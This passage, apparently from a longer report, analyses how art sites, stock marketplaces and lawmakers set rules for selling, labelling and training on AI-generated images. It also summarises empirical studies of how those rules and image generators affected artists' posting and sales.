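Adobe Stock, by contrast, announced on 5 December 2022 that it had begun letting contributors sell AI-made illustrations, with "transparent, clear labeling for customers", according to *Announcing the Adobe Stock policy on generative AI content* (MatHayward, 2022). Adobe passed much of the legal risk to the sellers. It tells them to check the licence of whatever generator they used, offers no advice on what those licences mean, and makes them guarantee that they hold the necessary rights. A hobbyist's guarantee would do little to protect Adobe if a film studio sued, though Adobe could still blame the contributor.

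Adobe also makes software for the people who would be generating AI images, and in March 2023 it launched its own generator, Firefly, trained partly on Adobe Stock. One anonymous Adobe Stock contributor wrote on Guadamuz's blog that they had received almost $200 for the use of their pictures.

Accepting AI images brought Adobe the surge in submissions that the smaller art sites had feared. By May 2025 almost half of the pictures on Adobe Stock were AI-generated, according to figures from the photographer Robert Kneschke in PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Kneschke wrote that new pictures used to appear within a few days but now sometimes waited more than two months for approval. That month Adobe (2025) capped how much each contributor could submit in a week and how much could be awaiting review. The caps applied to all contributors, including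 photographers.

### Posting allowed, payment refused

In Japan, several sites let people post AI images but not charge for them. In May 2023 pixiv, which still hosted labelled AI images, barred them from FANBOX, its subscription service, and from Requests, where fans commission pictures.

Lada's *Pixiv FANBOX Bans AI Art 'for the Time Being'* reprints pixiv's explanation that people were using AI alone to "create and profit from content" much faster than anyone could before. FANBOX was meant to support creators over time, and pixiv encouraged them to share their process and thoughts as well as finished work. Pixiv said it would warn people who broke the new rule, hide their posts or suspend their accounts.

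Pixiv had already separated requests for AI work from requests for traditional work, so customers knew what they were getting. But pixiv (2023) found that some customers sent the same request to several AI sellers and cancelled the others once one had been accepted. This mostly hurt sellers who used AI, so pixiv seems to have been protecting the practice of fans choosing a particular artist as much as the income of people who draw. It stopped new offers of AI work on 22 May and stopped sellers from accepting requests under existing offers a week later.

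Automaton reports that Skeb, a Japanese commission site, had accepted only work drawn by its creators since it opened in 2018, and that its founder confirmed in October 2022 that this existing rule excluded AI images. Some creators said they now had to confirm on delivery that a picture was not AI-generated.

DLsite, a Japanese shop that sells a lot of adult comics and illustrations, suspended AI sales that same month because it wanted a simple way to tell which works were AI-generated before it sold any more. It evidently resumed, because Lada reported in May 2023 that it was about to stop again. Its competitor FANZA kept selling AI work but required sellers to tag it and name the generator they had used.

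A community might accept AI images in a gallery but object when someone charges for them. One reason is that viewers can filter out pictures, but fans have limited money to spend. If a fan gives five dollars a month to someone who generates a hundred pictures a day, that money doesn't go to someone who draws four a month. Pixiv could rank AI images separately, but their makers would still compete with other artists for the same fans' money.

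The second reason is that a commission usually pays for someone's time and attention, as in the Chinese drawing bets, whereas a gallery visitor has paid nothing and can look at something else.

Selling AI images also raised the question of whose work the generator had learned from. The manga artist Haruka Fukui had drawn the line at making money, and some comments on Guadamuz's blog expressed the same feeling. One reader, whose brother had opened a print-on-demand shop with DALL·E pictures and made hundreds of dollars in a month, looked forward to a time when "We will no longer need to hire artists". Another called selling the pictures "straight up plagiarism". Few people had been that angry about Guadamuz's pictures of llamas in cafes, which illustrated a blog post.

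The case for a ban is weakest when buyers know a picture is AI-generated and want it anyway. Labels on FANZA and Pixiv were enough for these buyers, so Pixiv's ban makes sense only as a way to protect creators or the character of the service. Pixiv takes a commission on what creators sell, so the ban probably cost it some income in the short run. It may have judged that losing well-known illustrators would cost more.

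### Selling prompts and models

PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, opened in mid-2022. Sellers charged a few dollars for a prompt, often a template with gaps for the buyer to fill in, and the site kept 20%. Early users who considered prompts their property could now sell them.

Prompts are awkward to sell, though, because buyers can pass them on and copyright may not protect them. Guadamuz doubted that a prompt like "Cyberpunk llamas" was long enough to protect, though a detailed description of a llama in a spacesuit might be. Midjourney also showed most members' prompts to everyone for free. PromptBase's customers mainly bought other people's hours of trial and error, much of which they could find free on Reddit if they were willing to search.

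Models mattered more than single images, because a buyer could use a model to make any number of pictures. In December 2022 Unstable Diffusion, a group that had grown out of online communities making AI pornography, started a campaign on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. It wanted to train a model without the limits that Stability AI had introduced in Stable Diffusion 2. Kickstarter suspended the campaign less than two weeks after it began, by which time it had passed its $25,000 goal and collected more than $56,000 in pledges.

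Kickstarter's chief executive, Everette Taylor, wrote that the company had to side with creative work and the people behind it. Kickstarter would ask whether a project copied or mimicked an artist's work, and whether it exploited a community or put anyone at risk. Unstable Diffusion was open to both objections, since artists had not agreed to have their work used for training and people could use such a model to make sexual pictures of real people. It is hard to tell which concern mattered more to Kickstarter.

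Kickstarter's suspension cancelled the pledges, but the group could still train a model, and it then asked for donations on its own website. A platform's rules about payment applied only to that platform. Kickstarter controlled one source of money for a program that people could run at home, and pixiv's later ban on selling certain style models covered only pixiv.

### Who owns an unedited AI image?

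When Midjourney told its members that they owned their pictures, the company was promising not to claim the pictures itself. It could not create a copyright, which depends on the law. According to FindLaw's summary of the U.S. Copyright Office's position, a picture without a human author cannot be registered, and the public is free to copy and sell it.

For a few months, a comic book illustrated with Midjourney seemed to be an exception. Kashtanova, whose pictures Shutterstock would soon delete and restore, registered the copyright for *Zarya of the Dawn* on 15 September 2022. The Copyright Office reopened the case after learning from Kashtanova's social media posts how the comic's pictures had been made.

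On 21 February 2023, the Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova held copyright in the comic's words and in the selection and arrangement of its words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures. The Office reasoned that a prompt influences what Midjourney produces but does not control it, so the user is more like a client who describes a picture to an artist than like the artist. Kashtanova had also retouched some pictures in Photoshop, but the Office found the changes to the heroine's lips too slight to qualify for copyright. Someone who reprinted the whole comic would infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but someone who printed a single panel's picture on a mug, without the words, would not.

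The Office turned this into general guidance in March 2023. People registering a work had to disclose any AI-generated part that was more than trivial, and could claim only what a person had contributed. In September 2023 it refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, the Colorado prize-winner, because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had made. Allen said he had entered at least 624 prompts and revisions. The second part of the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025, confirmed that prompts alone do not currently give a user enough control to claim copyright in the output, however many times the user rewrites them. A person can still hold copyright in their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, or in substantial changes they make afterwards.

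Allen has a decent argument. A photographer does not control where every leaf falls but still owns the copyright in the photograph. If choosing a moment and an angle is enough to earn copyright, choosing one picture from hundreds might be too. The Copyright Office's position is that choosing among finished pictures is different from determining what is in them. Allen challenged the Office's decision in federal court in Colorado in 2024.

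In the best-known court case on copyright in AI images, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright law requires a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. The appeals court did not have to decide how much human work is enough, because Thaler had not claimed to be the author by writing a prompt.

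Under British copyright law, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. Guadamuz thought in 2022 that this was probably the person who wrote the prompt.

### What a seller can and cannot stop

If an American with a paid Midjourney plan generates a picture of a fox in a lighthouse and sells it unchanged as a poster, Midjourney's terms allow the sale but give the seller much less protection against competitors.

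| What someone else does | Can the seller stop it? |
|---|---|
| Copies the fox from the shop's page and sells posters of it | Generally no |
| Gets a nearly identical fox from the same prompt | No |
| Buys the file, agrees not to resell it, and resells it anyway | Possibly, by suing that buyer for breaking the agreement |
| Copies a short story that the seller wrote and printed below the fox | Yes, because the seller owns the words |
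| Sells fox posters under the seller's shop name | Usually, if customers would be misled |

The protection in the third row is weaker than it looks, because a contract binds only the people who made it. A stranger who downloads the file after the buyer posts it online has no agreement with the seller. Midjourney forbids its members to distribute other people's creations without permission, so the seller could report a copier who was a member. But under its terms, Midjourney stays out of disputes between its users and other people.

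Editing an AI image can give the seller copyright only in what they add. If the seller paints an elaborate scarf on an AI-generated fox, someone who copies the scarf may infringe, but someone who crops it out does not.

The problem is more serious when a client expects exclusivity. Expert Freelancing's *Midjourney for Freelancers in 2026* describes a hypothetical freelancer who sells an unedited AI logo for $4,000, after which a competitor screenshots it and uses it on a sales page. Neither the freelancer nor the client has a copyright claim. The client may still have a trademark claim once customers associate the logo with the business, but they probably won't a week after delivery.

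If an image looks too much like a film character, the character's owner can sue the seller, and a paid plan is no defence. Under Midjourney's terms, the user may also have to cover the company's costs. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney itself in 2025 over pictures of their characters.

### The selling rules in 2026

Midjourney still lets its subscribers sell what they make, and they keep their pictures if they cancel. Its terms no longer include the clause about unpaid members because Midjourney stopped offering free trials, according to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney ceases free trials as it unveils subscription plans*. Companies with more than $1 million in revenue now need a Pro or Mega plan, which cost $60 and $120 a month, according to Terms.Law's *Midjourney Commercial Use Rights* (2026). A member who enlarges someone else's picture does not own the result, and Midjourney's *Using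 Images & Videos Commercially* tells members to get the original creator's permission before using it. OpenAI warns its users that other people may receive similar output.

Adobe Stock still accepts labelled AI images and now accepts labelled AI video too. Adobe's *Generative AI illustrations submission guidelines* also tell sellers not to replicate other artists' styles and to avoid signature-like marks, which had upset Fur Affinity's owner in 2022. In September 2023, Getty launched an image generator trained only on its own licensed library, with legal protection for customers, but kept its ban on AI uploads from contributors.

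Pixiv did not say when it would lift its bans on AI images in FANBOX and Requests. Skeb's rule against AI images was not tied to a date, because they fall outside what the site has always sold.

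## Did the communities' rules work?

Some rules worked on the sites that made them. On the one art site where researchers have measured the effect of banning AI images, artists posted somewhat more after the ban. The effect of labels is harder to judge because pixiv introduced its labels within a month of the release of the image generator that made them necessary. The rules were least effective against harms that could spread from site to site, such as sexual images of real people.

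Most of the research measures how much artists posted or sold, which matters to any site that depends on them, but some rules had other goals. The moderators of r/Dune wanted less low-effort content, and their ban could achieve that even if nobody drew more.

### Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom

In early 2023 the Chinese art site Graffiti Kingdom banned AI images, including ones members had already uploaded. Less than two weeks later Lofter, another Chinese art site, opened its AI profile-picture generator. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, Ghose and Huang, 2026) measured how much artists posted on each site afterwards.

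The researchers compared artists who had been on a site for the same length of time. For example, an artist who joined Lofter ten months before the generator launched was in their eleventh month just after the launch. The researchers compared that month with the eleventh month of artists who had joined three to seven months before that artist, and so reached their eleventh month before the launch. If the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, the difference between them is the effect of the launch.

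On Lofter, artists posted about 23% less than expected in the first month and about 45% less in the second and third. On Graffiti Kingdom, they posted about 19% more in the first month and 13% more in the second, but by the third month the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Other calculation methods gave a smaller rise on Graffiti Kingdom, and with one of them it lasted six months. The fall on Lofter was much larger than this rise and appeared with every method.

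Lofter took its generator offline after two days, but its artists were still posting less six months later. Fu and colleagues conclude that artists were reacting more to what they inferred from the launch about the company's plans than to the tool itself. In *When Adding is Subtracting*, NYU Stern's summary of the research, they write that such decisions show people "how much their own skills and contributions will be valued". Artists who were popular, also posted on other sites or disliked AI cut back most. In their posts, artists mainly worried that AI would replace them, that its images were poor and that it infringed their copyright.

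The comparison has a weakness, because the two groups reached their eleventh month at different times. Image generators were improving quickly, and artists everywhere may have been more discouraged in the spring of 2023 than in the previous autumn. But that would have reduced posting on both sites, and posting rose on Graffiti Kingdom.

The two results may also be connected. Many Lofter artists had accounts elsewhere, and some may have taken their work to Graffiti Kingdom because they were angry at Lofter. If so, Lofter's mistake caused part of the rise at Graffiti Kingdom, and a ban might attract fewer artists when no competitor is angering its own.

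### Why artists posted less on DeviantArt

DeviantArt kept its generator, DreamUp. Lin compared 4,388 digital artists there with 559 who made physical objects such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork, which an image generator cannot produce. Neither group appeared to use AI. After DreamUp launched in November 2022, the digital artists' monthly posts fell 21% relative to the craft artists'. Artists in the sample had been posting about 1.4 works a month, so the drop was roughly one picture per artist every three months.

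The size of the effect is uncertain. A simpler statistical model estimated a 12% fall, which could have been due to chance, and versions that limited the influence of unusual artists estimated falls between 10% and 19%. DeviantArt had featured work by all the artists before 2021, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Lin also collected the data about ten months after the launch, when some of the angriest artists had already closed their accounts and could not be counted, so the true fall was probably larger.

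Lin also looked at 1,467 of these artists who had Instagram accounts where they posted. The digital artists among them posted less on DeviantArt, but Lin detected no drop on Instagram. They were evidently still making pictures but had become less willing to post them on DeviantArt. Pictures they posted on both sites got more likes and comments on Instagram than pictures they posted only on Instagram. That gap did not change significantly after the launch, so artists do not seem to have begun keeping their best work off DeviantArt.

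Lin thinks that artists were afraid of AI companies training on their work, and describes a study by Peukert and colleagues that supports this. They found that after a stock photography site released 25,000 of its images for AI research, the photographers whose work was included uploaded about 40% less and were more likely to leave. These photographers were reacting to the use of their own pictures, so competition from AI images cannot easily explain the difference between them and other photographers on the site.

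But DeviantArt had opted every picture out of AI datasets within two days of DreamUp's launch. Even after winning this concession, artists did not bring their pictures back, either because they did not trust the opt-out, which developers could ignore, or because they had other reasons to stay away, such as anger at the company or the growing number of AI images.

DeviantArt's label, compulsory from June 2023, is hard to judge for a different reason. Lin used it to check whether artists who had not mentioned AI were using it, and found the label on the work of only four of about eight thousand. This is reassuring about the study but weaker evidence of honesty, because the label depends largely on uploaders and will miss many who lie. Matatov and colleagues cite other researchers who found undisclosed AI images on DeviantArt after the rule took effect.

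A smaller study had results similar to Lin's. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) examined 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers on ArtStation and DeviantArt, and found that senior artists seemed to be uploading less while junior artists uploaded more. The study has no comparison group, and its explanation, that junior artists were using AI to work faster, is a guess.

### Pixiv before and after its rules

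Pixiv allowed AI images, with labels, a filter and separate rankings. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators there with comic artists, who faced far fewer AI images. They left out the roughly 0.5% of established artists who switched mainly to AI. After NovelAI released its generator on 3 October 2022, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists.

The fall was 14.3% for illustrators who linked to places where they sold their work, and 9.4% for the others. It was also larger among illustrators who drew characters from franchises that were popular with AI users. This is evidence that competition mattered as well as fear or principle. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often, and many artists find paying customers through bookmarks.

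Illustrators who faced the most competition from AI images began to avoid the tags that AI users favoured and to draw characters from a wider range of franchises.

Kim and colleagues' estimate is about half of Lin's, probably because, as they explain, the most productive 1% of artists cut back far more than the rest. A study of successful artists, like Lin's, will therefore find a bigger effect than one that covers a whole site.

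Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, followed pixiv for longer, collecting 15.2 million works posted between January 2022 and early January 2024. Uploaders had marked 16% of these as AI-generated. Weekly uploads rose by more than 50% between October 2022 and May 2023, but views and comments did not grow with them. In the first four months of 2023, 66,463 new artists who posted only human-made work joined the site, down from 69,326 in the same months of 2022, a fall Wei and Tyson put at 4.3%.

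Wei and Tyson also found that established artists were about as active as before, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but both findings can be true. If the site's growth led comic artists to post more while illustrators posted as much as before, illustrators would have fallen behind comic artists without posting any less. Wei and Tyson could not have seen this because they had no comparison group.

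Labels did not preserve pixiv's character. Adult works rose from about 20% of posts to more than 30%, and by December 2023 AI users were posting more than half of the adult works. Subjects also became less varied, because AI users concentrated on female characters. Members could avoid some of this by turning on the filter, but it was off by default.

Artists who used AI and those who didn't mostly kept to their own groups. Those who didn't use AI commented about five times as much on other human-made works as on AI ones. Pixiv's separate rankings may have encouraged this, but artists with little interest in AI images would probably have behaved the same way without the rankings.

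### Was it the rule or the technology?

None of the pixiv results can show what effect the labels had. NovelAI released its generator on 3 October 2022 and pixiv introduced the labels on 31 October, so October is the only month in which pixiv had the generator without the labels. The 10.1% fall that Kim and colleagues reported is the effect of the generator on a site that labelled and filtered AI images from the fifth week onwards. Without the labels, the fall might have been much larger or the same.

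In May 2023, pixiv restricted repeated imitation of one artist's style and stopped people from charging for AI work on FANBOX. Wei and Tyson found that weekly uploads then fell by about 10% and that the number of new artists joining recovered. The rules may not explain all of this, because pixiv changed several things that month, including its filter and its treatment of mass uploaders. Uploads of human-made work also fell, which Wei and Tyson attribute to artists leaving in protest at what they saw as the abuse of AI. If they are right, the same anger led to both the rules and some of the departures, and a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly count those departures as an effect of the rules. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by ending their data in March.

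A clean test would need a site that applied a rule in some places but not in others at the same time. One large stock image marketplace came close in December 2022, when it began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them but kept its ban on AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared the two categories in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They do not name the marketplace, but its policy matches the one Adobe Stock announced that month.

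Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market. AI images stayed banned in 395 of these markets, which were for brands such as Starbucks. If photographers were leaving the business for reasons unrelated to AI, they should have left the markets with and without the ban at about the same rate.

The communities' rules did not work. According to updated estimates that the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) published with a talk by Goldberg, markets that admitted AI images gained 136% more new images than they would have otherwise. Total sales rose by 82%. The number of artists selling work made without AI fell by 29%, their output by 15% and their sales by 28%.

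The first version of the study put the rise in total sales at 39%, less than half the later figure, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. The 2025 version also reported that AI images made the selection more varied, while the newer one reports that they cluster around similar content, which may limit their value.

Keeping the ban probably also somewhat affected the markets that Goldberg and Lam used for comparison. A photographer who stopped photographing tennis balls because of AI competition could switch to branded coffee cups, which would add human work to the protected markets and make the losses elsewhere look larger than they were.

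Even so, this is the best evidence that a ban protects the sales of people who work without AI, since the marketplace, the buyers and the period were the same. It is less useful for judging labels, because the marketplace required them wherever it allowed AI images, though these compulsory labels were not enough to prevent large losses.

| Study | What changed | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
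| Fu and colleagues | Lofter launched a generator | Artists at the same stage before the launch | 23% fewer works in the first month, about 45% fewer in the next two |
| Fu and colleagues | Graffiti Kingdom banned AI images | Artists at the same stage before the ban | 19% more works in the first month, fading by the third |
| Lin | DeviantArt launched DreamUp | Craft artists | 21% fewer works by digital artists |
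| Kim and colleagues | NovelAI launched, then pixiv added labels | Comic artists | 10.1% fewer works by illustrators |
| Wei and Tyson | Pixiv tightened its rules in May 2023 | None | About 10% fewer works of all kinds |
| Goldberg and Lam | A marketplace accepted labelled AI images | Searches for brands, where the ban stayed | 28% fewer sales of non-AI images, 82% more sales overall |

### Models of real people

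The rules of 2022 dealt mostly with participants in online art communities, such as artists, their customers and people posting AI images, and much less with the people shown in the images. Someone who could train a model on an illustrator's drawings could just as easily train one on photographs of an actress or a former classmate, and then use it to make sexual pictures of her.

The celebrity subreddits that Lloyd and colleagues counted often banned faked photographs of the celebrity they followed, but their moderators could remove the pictures only from their own subreddit.

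Civitai, a website for sharing models made from Stable Diffusion, opened in November 2022 and became the main source of style models and of models that reproduced a particular person's face and body. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe it as a fast-growing but less mature site with a great deal of non-consensual sexual imagery and copyright infringement. Its early rules prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed models of them, which anyone could download and combine at home with another model made for pornography.

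In late 2023 Civitai added "bounties", which let members offer a reward to whoever made the model they wanted. The news site 404 Media found that people were using them to request models of real women, including at least one who was not a public figure. Civitai did not ban models of real people until May 2025, two and a half years after it opened. It acted because the payment companies it relied on demanded the ban.

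Users then moved the models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models and data, where 404 Media had found about 5,000 of them by July 2025. A year later the problem there had spread beyond models of particular people. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of the nine top image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

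Hugging Face also began with few rules. In the summer of 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a text model he had trained on posts from an internet forum known for racist abuse. Gorwa and Veale write that the company had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive at first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings, but the staff eventually blocked it, though one user objected that "a model is a tool".

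That objection explains why hosting a model is harder to regulate than hosting a picture. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether to allow it, but can't see whether people are using a model that draws a woman's face to make birthday cards or pornography. The objection is weaker when the model was trained on one private person, since strangers have few good reasons to have it.

Licences could attach a rule to a model wherever it was used. Under a family of licences called OpenRAIL, people lose the right to use a model if they use it for certain purposes, including making realistic depictions of people or events without declaring them artificial. This disclosure rule applies, at least on paper, even to someone running a model at home. The share of models on Hugging Face with an OpenRAIL licence rose from about 0.5% in late September 2022 to nearly 10% at the end of January 2023.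 But to enforce the rule, whoever issued the licence would have to find out about the misuse and act on it.

Enforcing licences also gave hosts a good deal of discretion. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that generated singing in an imitation of Xi Jinping's voice, citing an underlying project's licence, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would regard such a model as legitimate satire.

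### When moving a picture is enough

A community's rule could work even if the images it removed appeared on another site. The moderators of r/Dune invited people to take their AI pictures to r/DuneAI. The complaint was about what filled r/Dune, so nobody there was worse off if the pictures were posted elsewhere. A rule that applies in one place is enough for a problem like this.

Style mimicry was harder for any one site to address. Greg Rutkowski's name was attached to pictures all over the web, so a ban on Fur Affinity did not help someone searching for his paintings. Sexual images of real women were harder still, because they harm the woman wherever people share them, and she may not belong to any community that could make a rule. Moving the models from Civitai to Hugging Face did almost nothing to protect these women.

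Disclosure rules partly worked. Visitors to pixiv can see from a label that an image is AI-generated, but the label can be lost when someone saves the image and posts it elsewhere.

### Ranchers, comedians and fan creators

People often manage without law. Robert Ellickson's *Order without Law* (1991) describes ranchers in Shasta County, California, whose cattle sometimes strayed onto neighbours' land. The law made owners pay for accidental damage in some parts of the county but generally not in others. Neighbours mostly ignored the difference. They expected owners to look after their animals and put right any damage, kept a rough mental tally of favours and debts, and gossiped about anyone who behaved badly. In extreme cases they threatened to harm the animals.

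Ellickson argued that norms like these develop in close-knit groups, where members have some power over one another and news travels easily, and that they tend to benefit members as a whole. When a driver hit a cow on the highway, the rancher and driver were usually strangers, and they turned to insurers and the law.

Comedians are a closer parallel to illustrators. Copyright protects the wording of a joke but not the idea behind it, and a lawsuit costs far more than most jokes are worth. Dotan Oliar and Christopher Sprigman interviewed stand-up comedians for *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)* (2008) and found that comedians had a rule against stealing jokes, which covered ideas as well as wording. A comedian who thought another had stolen a joke would confront them, tell other comedians and perhaps refuse to appear on the same bill. Illustrators likewise wanted protection for their styles,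 which copyright did not give them.

Casey Fiesler and Amy Bruckman interviewed people who write stories and make art about existing characters for *Creativity, Copyright, and Close-Knit Communities* (2019). These fan creators described very similar unwritten rules, such as crediting other people's work, and the rules were effective. Fiesler and Bruckman attribute this partly to a strong shared identity. They also recommend formal rules that support a community's existing norms. Fur Affinity's ban arguably did this, since furry artists already disapproved of tracing.

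In all three groups, members interacted repeatedly, agreed on what was wrong and could easily punish it. The communities that dealt with AI images met these conditions to very different degrees.

| Setting | Repeated contact | Shared values | Cheap and effective punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook users, 2021 | Yes | Mostly | Unclear, since there were few known disputes |
| Chinese character commissions | Yes | Yes | Effective, but sometimes against innocent artists |
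| Stock marketplace | Yes, between seller and company | Not needed | Yes, the company could remove all of a seller's images |
| Large subreddits | Little, for newcomers | Partly | Cheap, but a banned user could lose very little |
| Sites for sharing models | Little | No | Weak until payment companies intervened |

Values differed most sharply over style models. Ogbogu Kalu, who trained a model on Hollie Mengert's drawings, was not in her profession and had not known her work. He did not need illustrators to hire him, recommend him or share a stage with him. He was more like the driver on the highway than a neighbouring rancher. The opinions that might have mattered to him were those of other Stable Diffusion users, who were divided.

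Communities also need to know who has broken a norm, which was seldom a problem in the older cases. A rancher can usually find out whose cow is in the field, and comedians recognise their own jokes. A moderator looking at a fantasy painting often cannot tell whether AI made it, which is how r/Art came to ban Ben Moran. Easy punishment is dangerous here because moderators can punish the wrong person just as easily.

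The stock marketplace shows that rules can work without contact between members. Goldberg and Lam trusted its labels because a seller caught lying would have their account suspended and lose every image they had for sale. All images cost the same, so lying could not bring a higher price. Sellers therefore had reason to be honest even if they did not care what other sellers thought of them. By contrast, someone with a new account on a large subreddit has almost nothing to lose by breaking the rules.

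### Did the rules only protect established artists?

Norms that suit a group's members can be bad for everyone else. Ellickson pointed to whalers, whose customs settled who owned a whale without much fighting but did nothing to stop them from killing too many. By the same reasoning, illustrators who banned AI images could simply have been keeping out competitors.

Some evidence supports this view. Buyers at the stock marketplace chose AI images when they could, and total sales rose. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Waikar (2025) reports that Goldberg thinks the artists who left were mostly the weaker ones. Goldberg and Lam conclude that their findings do not support banning AI from creative markets. A ban would also have kept out people who had ideas for pictures but could not draw.

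The word "incumbents" fits pixiv only partly, however. Illustrators who joined after NovelAI's launch did post about 90% of all AI works there, and newcomers who mainly used AI uploaded about 15 works a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. But the surge in AI images also put off newcomers, since fewer people who made their own pictures were joining. A beginner with no followers has more to lose from a crowded front page than a famous illustrator whose fans already know where to look. Rules that limited AI images therefore favoured newcomers who made their own pictures over those who used AI.

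The weaker artists who left the stock marketplace may have included beginners who could not yet compete with a generator but needed early sales to keep practising. Goldberg and Lam measured quality when images went on sale, so they could not tell how many of these artists would have improved.

The complaint about incumbents also depends on how much of the market a rule covers. Newgrounds and Graffiti Kingdom could not stop anyone from making or selling AI images, and people who wanted them could easily find them elsewhere. Such a site is like a life-drawing club that does not admit photographs. The complaint is much stronger against a marketplace that most buyers use, because a ban there would deny many of them something they evidently want.

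## When did the law arrive, and did it take anything from the communities?

Some laws came before the communities had made any rules. In 2019 the European Union gave copyright owners a way to refuse automated copying of their work, and from January 2020 China and California had laws about labelling deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings of people and events. But art sites had labels for ordinary AI pictures, such as a painting of a dragon, before the law did. The EU, China, California and South Korea have the best-known AI laws, but none has passed a law to stop people from imitating an artist's visual style with AI or selling the results. In those places, the only rules on style and resale written for AI images are still those of sites and companies.

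Artists also took their complaints to lawmakers and judges. Officials heard them, but it is hard to find a binding rule that resulted.

### Why law tends to come late

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy writer David Collingridge, gives the classic explanation of why laws lag behind new technology. While a technology is new, a government can change it fairly easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

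Image generators fit the description well. In early 2021, when hobbyists were running them in notebooks on Google's machines, nobody could have known that one Polish painter's name would end up in tens of thousands of prompts. By autumn 2022 it was obvious, but Stability AI had already given its program away, and no government could take back the copies. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse if they proved wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem.

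Gary Marchant, an American law professor, described a related "pacing problem" in a 2011 essay on the gap between new technologies and the law. He attributed it to statutes based on a fixed view of a technology, which goes out of date, and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to act. In Marchant's account, a government may take years to act even when it knows what to do, whereas Collingridge described a government that does not know.

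The usual reply is that early law can lock in the wrong rule. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already provides an example. From February 2025 it required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Seventeen months later the EU weakened this to a duty to support staff in learning about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the strict version did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones. The EU also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, because the technical standards were not ready.

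In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act requires too much of companies and that its amendments are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU realized it had legislated badly but gave itself more time instead of correcting the law.

The AI Act's rule on deepfakes has aged much better. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before most people had heard of image generators, and the version that now applies is quite similar. It covers pictures that would fool somebody, whichever program made them.

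### What lawmakers had done before the art sites acted

Deepfakes reached the public in late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Lawmakers were responding to these videos, and to the fear of fake footage of politicians, several years before complaints about Midjourney began. In June 2019 Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a bill in the US Congress that would have required makers of deepfakes to watermark them, but it did not pass. That autumn California prohibited people from maliciously distributing deceptive footage of a candidate in the 60 days before an election, unless it was labeled as manipulated. China issued rules requiring conspicuous labels on fake audio and video made with deep learning. The California and Chinese rules took effect on 1 January 2020, and neither covered AI-generated fantasy art.

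The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to *European Commission*, the European Audiovisual Observatory's report on it. Article 1 of the proposal, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), lists transparency rules for systems that generate or manipulate content among the law's subjects. Article 52(3) would require anyone using AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it was artificial. Angelica Fernandez, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, was surprised that a general AI law covered deepfakes at all and doubted that anyone could enforce the duty.

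Newgrounds banned Artbreeder pictures in the same year, but the ban covered only one kind of image and did not require labels. The site's requirement to mention AI backgrounds dates from August 2022. Laws therefore required disclosure of realistic fakes before the communities did. The EU's rule remained a non-binding proposal for three more years, but the Chinese and Californian laws were already in force.

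The training opt-out is a clearer case because it was binding across the EU. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to works to copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. This permission does not apply if the copyright owner has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate way, such as by "machine-readable means" for material online. Negotiators added Article 4 late in the process, after a proposal by the Dutch delegation. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to put it into national law.

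DeviantArt introduced its "noai" tag in November 2022, 17 months after that deadline. European illustrators had a legal right to refuse before Stable Diffusion existed, but few of them seem to have used it. One reason is that the directive named no particular mark for refusing, and no art site offered one. DeviantArt's tag gave artists a mark, but the site based it on its own terms of service, which in Europe were a weaker foundation than the directive.

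The directive also settled the question that divided DeviantArt from ArtStation by letting developers copy unless the owner reserves the right. Tim Sweeney defended this default at Christmas 2022, and protesters wanted to reverse it. People who think artists should have to agree first would say that an early law set the wrong rule. Article 4 requires the reservation to come from the copyright owner, so it is also unclear whether a site can refuse on behalf of everyone who posts there. A tag that DeviantArt adds to a gallery its owner abandoned years ago may not count, although the site could argue that members accepted it with the terms of service.

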